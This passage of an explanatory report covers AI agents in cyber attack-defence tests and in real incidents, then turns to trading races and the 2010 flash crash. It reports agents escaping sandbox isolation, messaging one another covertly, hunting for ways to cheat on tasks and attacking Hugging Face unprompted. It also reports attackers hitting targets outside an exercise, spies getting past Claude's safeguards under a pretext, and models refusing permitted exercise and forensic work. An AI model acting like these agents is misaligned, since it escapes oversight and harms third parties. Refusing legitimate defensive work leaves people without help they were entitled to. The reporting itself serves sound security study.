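Defending the whole network stopped the attacker completely, whichever model was defending. A central Opus 4.6 agent did this on 30 machines for $1.31, while 30 separate Opus 4.6 agents cost $63. But on the larger network, the defenders succeeded by blocking traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored only what the attacker captured, not uptime. This defence would have failed under either of Balassone and colleagues' stricter definitions.

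The other tests used two professional training networks from the company CYBER RANGES, one modelled on a technology firm and the other on a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. These tests measured how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender received the administrative passwords, complete documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
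|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firm | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h over five sessions | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

At the technology firm, the attacker beat both defenders. The Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords of all the user accounts but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found one of the new passwords in its records and used it to take over the network. Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker, while the alias2-mini defender took about 20 minutes. But alias2-mini never changed the passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out. When this network had no defender, the attacker used only default and reused passwords, not software flaws, so the kind of patching that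 DARPA's contest rewarded would not have stopped that attack.

The defenders' success on the other network is less clear than the drop from 16 captured machines to none suggests, because the attacker had more time when there was no defender. It took about 48 hours to capture all 16, and in one undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes it captured only three. The defended runs lasted less than seven hours, though the researchers ended them because the attacker had stopped making progress. The Opus 4.6 defender did stop the attacker, detecting it after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. In that run, strong passwords that were already in place did more than the defender to stop the attacker.

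Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the technology firm, which lost 6 machines with a defender and 11 without one. The range excludes the tests with one guarded machine, where the attacker captured at least 60% of the files, and the alias2-mini run in which the defender made no difference.

The sample is small here too, with only one defended run for each model on each professional network. The researchers acknowledge that results vary between runs and need proper statistical testing. They told the attacker to be stealthy, but it set off thousands of alerts, so the tests probably overstate how easily a defender would spot a careful intruder. The commercial interest is also stronger here, because the paper promotes an Alias Robotics model and some of its authors work for CYBER RANGES.

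When a defender blocked the attacking agents, the agents sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, including the platform that hosted it. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a computer they both used, read the passwords in them and bypassed the defences. The researchers then had to forbid certain targets explicitly and keep the two sides on separate machines.

### AI defenders against professional attackers

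The US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is closer to real work. Student teams administer a simulated commercial network and try to keep it running while security professionals attack it for two days, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths*.

In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents, working with little human help, in a cybersecurity contest. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the team finished seventh of 11. The other ten teams each had eight students and had won a regional contest. Two professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, used Anthropic's Claude Code to plan and carry out attacks on the AI team. Claude was therefore largely competing against Claude, with experienced people directing the attacking side.

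The AI's seventh place is hard to interpret because the teams faced different attackers. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, Qweary (2026), one of the attackers, explains that each team had its own group of two to four attackers. Qweary's group considered the student team it attacked exceptional, and that team finished sixth, just ahead of the AI. A different pairing of attackers and teams might have changed the order.

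Claude had entered two regional rounds of the same competition in 2025, and Anthropic reports that it came 10th of 28 and then 6th of 9. In the earlier round, the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams. In the later one, the students had to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude didn't. Seventh among national finalists is probably a better result than either, but three placings under different conditions aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

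The attackers' experience suggests that AI currently achieves more when experts use it than it could alone. One of Cowen's agents noticed a badly secured new program and broke into the machine while Cowen was out getting lunch. But another attacker's agent installed malicious software on its own operator's computer to see what the software would do. Cowen and Anderson kept their agents on narrow tasks and watched for mistakes like this.

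Safeguards also affected the contest. According to Qweary, several attackers' AI models refused to attack the simulated industrial equipment, even though the exercise allowed it. Such refusals help defenders only against attackers whose models have these safeguards.

### Tests with someone on guard

Most tests of AI hacking still leave the target undefended, and the best models now fail few of them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, reused hacking challenges from an earlier experiment in which people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real security knowledge.

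Two OpenAI models have broken into the hardest simulated network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

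The warning is reasonable, because many real networks have nobody watching them. But the test doesn't measure the balance between offence and defence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Some evidence suggests that a live defender would still make a difference. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 52% on evasion, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, defenders who watch their networks closely should keep some of their advantage.

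Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. They add that tests without defenders don't measure how much AI helps the defending side. The tests they want would cost more, and the results would depend on how good the defenders are. The earlier experiments suggest that the scoring must also count uptime, or a defender can win by switching everything off. They also suggest that both sides should spend comparable amounts and that there must be enough runs to separate skill from luck. Finally, they suggest that the attacker should be able to study the defence and attack again, since the KataGo defences that stopped one attacker often failed against the next.

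## What has happened when automated attacks met real defences?

Unlike most of these tests, real incidents involve defenders with a business to keep running. But outsiders learn only about attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. In three of the four cases below, AI agents did most of the attacking. In the other, AI helped researchers turn old flaws into a working attack, and site owners then rushed to install the fix. Only one case has documented use of AI by both attackers and defenders.

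### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them.

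The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The spies got around its safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, far more than a person could. But the campaign depended on people more than the percentage suggests. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

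Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran through the company's own service. Its threat intelligence team banned the accounts and added ways to flag similar activity. That defence wouldn't work against spies running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell how much the victims lost or how well their defences worked.

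### An agent takes over after the break-in

The security company Sysdig observed a faster attack on 10 May 2026. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes how, in less than an hour, an attacker broke into a publicly accessible data-analysis program, found two sets of cloud credentials there and used them to reach and copy a database. Sysdig concluded that an AI agent had run everything after the initial break-in.

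Sysdig's conclusion that an agent was involved is less certain than Anthropic's. Anthropic could read the instructions the spies gave Claude, while Sysdig had to infer from the attacker's behaviour. Speed alone doesn't prove that an agent was involved, because ordinary scripts are fast too.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could turn them into a working attack, so they went unfixed, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In early August 2026, the security firm Calif turned them into one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password.

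Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said that AI had let one person do in a week what would have taken a world-class team months (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Wiz and Google both profit from demand for AI security, but the vulnerable code was more than a decade old, which supports the general point.

The repair took much longer than a week. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one of the flaws for months. The developers planned to give the fix secretly to the biggest web hosts before publishing it.

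Details of the flaws leaked on 20 October. Their reference numbers appeared on forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10 (the real score was 9.2), and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The developers released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. One of them, Daniel Scherzer, sent out the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), and governments across Europe began taking servers offline.

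Site owners then had to install the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes securing more than 300 websites within 24 hours. The account partly promotes the software involved, but it plausibly attributes the speed to the team already having a list of which servers ran which version of PHP and a way to update them automatically.

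Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Whittaker suspects that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Mass activity began soon after the fix was released, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

In late October, the security commentator Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attackers, but knew of no breach at a real organisation.

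One reason is that the attack was hard to carry out. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, estimates that an attacker might have to try 50,000 combinations of software version and server setup, at about ten seconds each. That would take nearly six days, and normal traffic on a busy site would force the attacker to repeat many attempts. The site's owner would probably notice the attack. Small, unprotected sites were easier targets, and one researcher took about 19 hours to break into a decoy server containing $2,000 in Bitcoin.

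Whittaker also credits the ten weeks of secrecy, which gave the big hosts time to prepare. The next flaw might be easier to exploit, or news of it might leak sooner.

The known harm was therefore mostly downtime and lost sleep. Luitjes mocks security vendors for telling people to patch within 15 minutes, but agrees that the fix was urgent. The fix was also incomplete. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from the original repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

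### The arithmetic of a patch race

A website is exposed from the moment attackers have an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, until its owner installs the fix. If both sides start looking for the flaw on the same day, then:

exposure = (time for defenders to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it) − time for attackers to get an exploit

If the result is negative, the defenders finished first and exposure is zero. The times in this example are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

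| Scenario (times in days) | Defenders find flaw | Write fix | Install fix | Attackers get exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| AI makes both sides' discovery 10 times faster | 6 | 20 | 30 | 9 | 47 |
| AI also makes writing the fix 10 times faster | 6 | 2 | 30 | 9 | 29 |
| Installation is 10 times faster too | 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

In this example, without AI, the defenders find the flaw 30 days before the attackers have an exploit. Writing and installing the fix takes 50 days, so systems are exposed for 20. If AI makes discovery ten times faster for both sides, the defenders' lead shrinks to 3 days and exposure rises to 47. Writing the fix faster helps, but exposure falls below 20 days only if installation speeds up too.

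The calculation treats the two sides as independent, but attackers can learn from a published fix, as rivals could in the 2016 tournament. Suppose attackers don't know about a flaw until the fix comes out, and then need one day to build an exploit from it. A site that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 29 of them, however early the defenders found the flaw.

For PHP, the ten weeks of secrecy added to exposure only if attackers had an exploit during that time. If the attempt on 17 October used a working exploit, a site that updated on 21 October had been exposed for at least four days, and one still unpatched at the end of the month had been exposed for at least two weeks. A host that installed the fix early enough may not have been exposed at all.

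DARPA's 2025 contest showed that AI is already good at the steps that come before installing a fix. Installation is harder to speed up because it depends on millions of separate owners, some of whom don't know what software they run. Alspach notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer get regular updates, so some owners who run them may never install a fix.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

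Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached it through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They also used this service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

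OpenAI then let METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

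The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Many of them had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would show they had succeeded. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had got the codes, and they hoped to learn more about that system from files on Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the codes alone would probably have been enough.

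OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning, and because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In the records, agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, then joined it to help the group.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents ran their first commands on one of the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access in several parts of its network, according to OpenAI's technical report. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face later reconstructed took place on 11 July.

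The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

#### How the victim responded

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts connected several warning signs and flagged the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords.

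Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay came after the software had detected something.

The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Similar safeguards had hindered some attackers in the student competition described earlier, but here they hindered only the victim, because OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on the agents it was testing.

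#### How OpenAI missed it

OpenAI had more chances to notice. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaw they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face stopped it and four days after the company announced it.

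These findings are unusually well documented because the victim, the agents' owner and outside investigators all published accounts. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators had only six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts may be inaccurate. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says the report discloses any important removals.

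### How much of this was machine against machine?

Very few public cases involve AI on both sides, despite security companies' talk of war at machine speed. Of these four, only the Hugging Face incident clearly does. Even there, the defenders' AI mostly raised the alarm and reconstructed what had happened, while people did much of the work to shut the attackers out. None of the published accounts describes attacking and defending agents responding to each other's moves, as they did in the experiments.

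The Claude campaign is a partial exception, since Anthropic monitored and blocked the attackers' use of its service. But Anthropic was enforcing its own rules rather than using AI to defend a target's network. In the PHP emergency, AI made the exploit possible, but there is no public evidence that AI agents carried out the attempts that followed.

Claims that an attack was the first of its kind also need care. Anthropic called the Claude campaign the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Zero Hunt describes the May intrusion as apparently the first in which an agent took over after the break-in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the July attack the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Anthropic's claim and the Alliance's can both be true, because people directed the Claude campaign but not the attack on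 Hugging Face. Zero Hunt's claim is harder to defend, because Claude had already done most of the work inside its targets' networks in 2025.

There have probably been more cases than have been made public. Companies often have little reason to publicise a break-in, and victims may not be able to tell what attacked them. Hugging Face recognised that it was dealing with AI agents, but didn't know which model they used or who was running them until OpenAI contacted it.

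The attacks were also slower than the marketing suggests. The intrusion Sysdig observed took most of an hour, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted days. A person can still step in at that pace if an alert reaches someone who takes it seriously.

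## What happens when trading programs race and react to one another?

On a stock exchange, a contest between trading programs can be over in ten millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to step in. Exchanges record every order, so researchers know much more about these contests than about most cyberattacks. They have focused on two problems: programs that race each other, and programs that react to each other in ways that make prices collapse.

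### How being first makes money

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader can add an offer to the list and wait, or trade at once by accepting an existing offer. The exchange fills the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest. Market makers are firms that post offers to both buy and sell, hoping to profit from the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

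Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 100 shares at £9.99 and sell 100 at £10.01. Each time an ordinary customer accepts one of these offers, the market maker earns 1p a share, or £1. Then the price of a related asset jumps, and every firm watching can tell that the share is now worth £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.01 is out of date, or stale. Whoever accepts it makes 4p a share, or £4, at the market maker's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

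Suppose also that five firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same moment and react equally fast. Four try to buy, and the market maker tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and which one comes first is random. The market maker is too late four times in five and loses £3.20 per jump on average.

To break even, the market maker needs 3.2 ordinary trades for every jump. If it gets only 1.2, it has to double its spread by buying at £9.98 and selling at £10.02. It then earns £2 on each ordinary trade, or £2.40 per jump, which covers the £2.40 it loses to snipers. Ordinary customers pay for those losses through the wider spread, even though they aren't in the race.

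### The flash crash of 2010

Market makers can also withdraw or reach the limit of what they can buy, and then prices can fall far and fast. This happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures trading, and the SEC, which regulates share trading, completed the official account of the crash, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later analysed the records of every trade in that market.

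At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the program sells 9,000 contracts, and each changes hands five times within a minute. That creates 45,000 contracts of volume, so the program sells 9% of that, or 4,050 more, in the next minute, even if no new buyers want to hold them. If each contract changed hands about 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), the program's own sales would generate enough volume to keep it selling at the same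 pace.

Fast traders did pass contracts among themselves that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, the most active of the firms that buy and sell all day while holding little. They did 29% of the day's trading, yet together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

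Other traders took most of the difference. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis cheaply and sold the matching shares at the same time. This helped the E-mini market but spread the fall to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had collected, and prices fell much further. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

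At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Falling prices had set off many small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

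The timing suggests that the pause helped, plausibly because five seconds gave buyers time to notice that the price was too low and to place orders before the next sale. But nobody knows how the price would have moved without the pause.

### Who or what caused the crash?

The official report did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that many outlets had identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

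The sale of 75,000 contracts was unusually large. No other trader had changed its overall position by as much in a single day that year. By 2:45 the program had sold six times as many contracts as the fast traders and market makers together were willing to hold. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, the company that runs the exchange, put the day's total at 5.7 million contracts. The sale was only 1.3% of that, but most of the total came from traders who bought and sold repeatedly.

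Duffy also argued that CME's markets had worked properly. CME had an interest in that conclusion, although its safeguard did work. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and buyers were already scarce when the program started.

People also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that about half of its orders were to sell immediately.

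In 2015, US authorities also blamed the 2010 flash crash partly on Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. They charged him with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, in order to push prices down, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. He had used the method on many other days without a crash, so it can explain only part of what happened in 2010.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in a draft of *The Flash Crash*, concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version instead emphasises its finding that the relationship between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour.

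These conclusions are compatible, because a program that quickly sells whatever it has just bought does no harm when there are many buyers but makes things worse when there are few. Testing the fast traders' programs on an ordinary day would therefore have revealed no problem.

The official report and the academic paper aren't independent evidence, because the report relied partly on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. Still, the trading records support Chilton's view better than any explanation based on a single cause. A large, badly designed sale reached the market when traders were already nervous and the usual buyers had little capacity to take on more.

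### Why firms keep buying speed

Flash crashes are rare, but the race for stale prices goes on all day. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of exchanges rather than the traders. In the example above, each of the five firms wins one race in five. If one buys a faster connection, it wins every time, so the others have to buy one too. Each firm then wins one race in five again, but all five have paid for the equipment. The firms are in the same position as two agents flooding a shared job queue.

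The prize for coming first doesn't shrink as trading firms get faster, because one of them still beats the others. Firms measured the race in thousandths of a second around 2010, and now measure it in millionths or even billionths. To save time, they have built microwave links between cities, moved their trading rules from software onto specialised chips, and rented space next to the exchanges' computers.

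For years nobody knew how much these races cost, because ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed. If five firms race and one wins, the other four firms' attempts are missing from the data. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used the legal powers of Britain's financial regulator to obtain every message that the London Stock Exchange had received and sent, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

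For the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that scale the exchange's computers are slightly unpredictable, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived second.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But there were 537 races a day in each of 100 companies' shares, which adds up to about £107,000 a day. Races accounted for 22% of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Those six firms took about 80% of the stale offers but had posted only 42% of them, so much of their profit came from other traders.

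Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax on trading of about 0.5 basis points (0.005%), or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Ending it would cut investors' cost of trading by about 17%. They estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets to be around $5 billion a year.

The worldwide figure is the weakest of these, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to all the others. The share of trading that happens in races also depends on what counts as a race. It doubled to 44% when Aquilina and colleagues counted messages up to three milliseconds apart. Budish had helped devise the remedy that the results support, so a repeat of the study by researchers with no stake in that remedy would be useful.

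The E-mini records support the same conclusion, though. In the three days before the flash crash, whenever the 16 fast accounts bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for at least 20 seconds, as one would expect if they were picking off stale offers.

### Auctions instead of races

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

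Holding an auction every 100,000 microseconds (a tenth of a second) would make small differences in speed nearly worthless. Suppose one firm reacts 10 microseconds faster than another. The faster firm benefits only if news arrives in the 10 microseconds of each interval when it can still get an order into the current auction and the slower firm can't. That happens with about one piece of news in 10,000.

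Auctions would also change what happens when a market maker fails to cancel in time. In the earlier example, all four snipers would reach the same auction, where arriving first gives no advantage. They would have to outbid one another for the shares, which would push the price from £10.01 towards £10.05. Most of the gain would then go to the market maker instead of the snipers.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that market makers would post more offers if they feared snipers less, which should make small flash crashes less likely. This is plausible, but a sale as large as the one in 2010 could still overwhelm market makers.

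The case against auctions comes mostly from high-speed trading firms. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, objects in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that traders couldn't see firm offers during each interval or know until it ended whether their own orders had gone through. That would make it harder to keep prices consistent between related assets.

Auctions ignore who came first, so they also need a new way to divide shares when buyers want more than are available. Dividing them in proportion to order size rewards exaggeration. If two buyers each ask for 100 shares and only 100 are available, each gets 50. If one of them asks for 300 instead, that buyer gets 75.

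#### What happened in Taiwan

Taiwan's stock exchange had long used batch auctions, most recently one every five seconds, before it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Two studies of the change reached opposite conclusions.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison market** | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| **Losses to better-informed or faster traders** | Rose | Not measured |
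| **Cost of trading** | Rose overall | Fell |
| **Trading volume** | Rose | Rose |
| **Quality of prices** | Mixed results | Improved |

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) studied the 100 largest companies and found that, as Budish's theory predicts, market makers lost more to traders who acted on news before they could update their prices. Market makers' other costs and profits fell, but in heavily traded shares this offset only part of the increase, so investors paid more. In less traded shares, the two effects cancelled out.

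Citadel Securities' strongest result is that depth, the number of shares on offer close to the market price, more than doubled in Taiwan and hardly changed in Hong Kong. But the E-mini market also had plenty of depth on the morning of the flash crash, and nearly all of it had gone by the time traders needed it.

The firm's other results are less convincing. Auctions have no continuously quoted spread, so the firm measured the size of two-minute price movements instead. These movements fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%, and the firm treated that one drop as evidence of narrower spreads, more stable prices and more accurate prices. Stable prices aren't necessarily accurate, because a price that doesn't respond to news is also stable.

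Citadel Securities also says that volume rose by an extra 15%, subtracting Hong Kong's growth of 80% from Taiwan's 95%. But Taiwan's volume grew by a factor of 1.95 and Hong Kong's by 1.8, so Taiwan gained only about 8% relative to Hong Kong. More trading isn't always a benefit, and Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused the increase in Taiwan.

Their study is the more reliable of the two. It measured the costs directly, compared Taiwan with a country that handled the pandemic similarly, and got the same results over several periods. Citadel Securities also profits from continuous trading. But neither study can fully separate the effects of the switch from those of the start of the pandemic or the new order types that the exchange introduced at the same time. Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest,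 so shorter ones might work better or worse.

#### Why few exchanges have tried them

Exchanges earn money from trading volume, and races create volume. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why exchanges have shown little interest in a design that might save investors money.

The exceptions are small. Cboe, which runs exchanges in several countries, launched auctions during the trading day in Europe in 2015, according to The TRADE. In the US, the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2021) allowed Cboe to add them to one of its smaller exchanges, BYX. Cboe mainly wanted to attract large orders that were moving away from public exchanges, and planned to keep continuous trading alongside the auctions.

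Running auctions alongside a continuous market can't end the race, because snipers can keep trading in the continuous market. It is also hard to draw conclusions from this arrangement, because traders choose which of the two to use. Markets Media reports that in Europe, where auctions made up only a small part of trading, regulators traced much of their growth to shares that had reached legal limits on trading in "dark" venues, which hide orders. Those traders had moved to auctions because the rules shut them out of dark venues.

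### When many agents share one model

Language models are unlikely to win these races, because one that takes a second to respond is 100,000 times too slow for a race decided in 10 microseconds. They are better suited to slower decisions, such as what to buy and when to sell. Those decisions can be dangerous too. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts in 2010 was dangerous because it sold so many regardless of price, not because it was fast.

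One worry is herding, in which many traders do the same thing at the same time. If many firms use agents built on the same language model, a mistake in the model could lead all the agents to sell at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this risk mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Their analysis is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in a personal capacity.

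Their central argument is that adding more agents doesn't spread the risk if the agents share a weakness. For example, suppose each agent wrongly decides to sell on 5% of days. On any given day, an average of 5% of agents are wrong, however many there are. The effect on the market depends on how far the share strays from that average. The table gives the share's standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, in percentage points.

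| Number of agents | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes have a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 9.7 |

If 10,000 agents make mistakes independently, their combined behavior is very predictable, and other traders can easily absorb the few who sell wrongly. If the mistakes are even modestly correlated, the figure never falls below about 9.7, no matter how many agents join. Most days are calmer than average, but on a few days a large share of the agents sell together.

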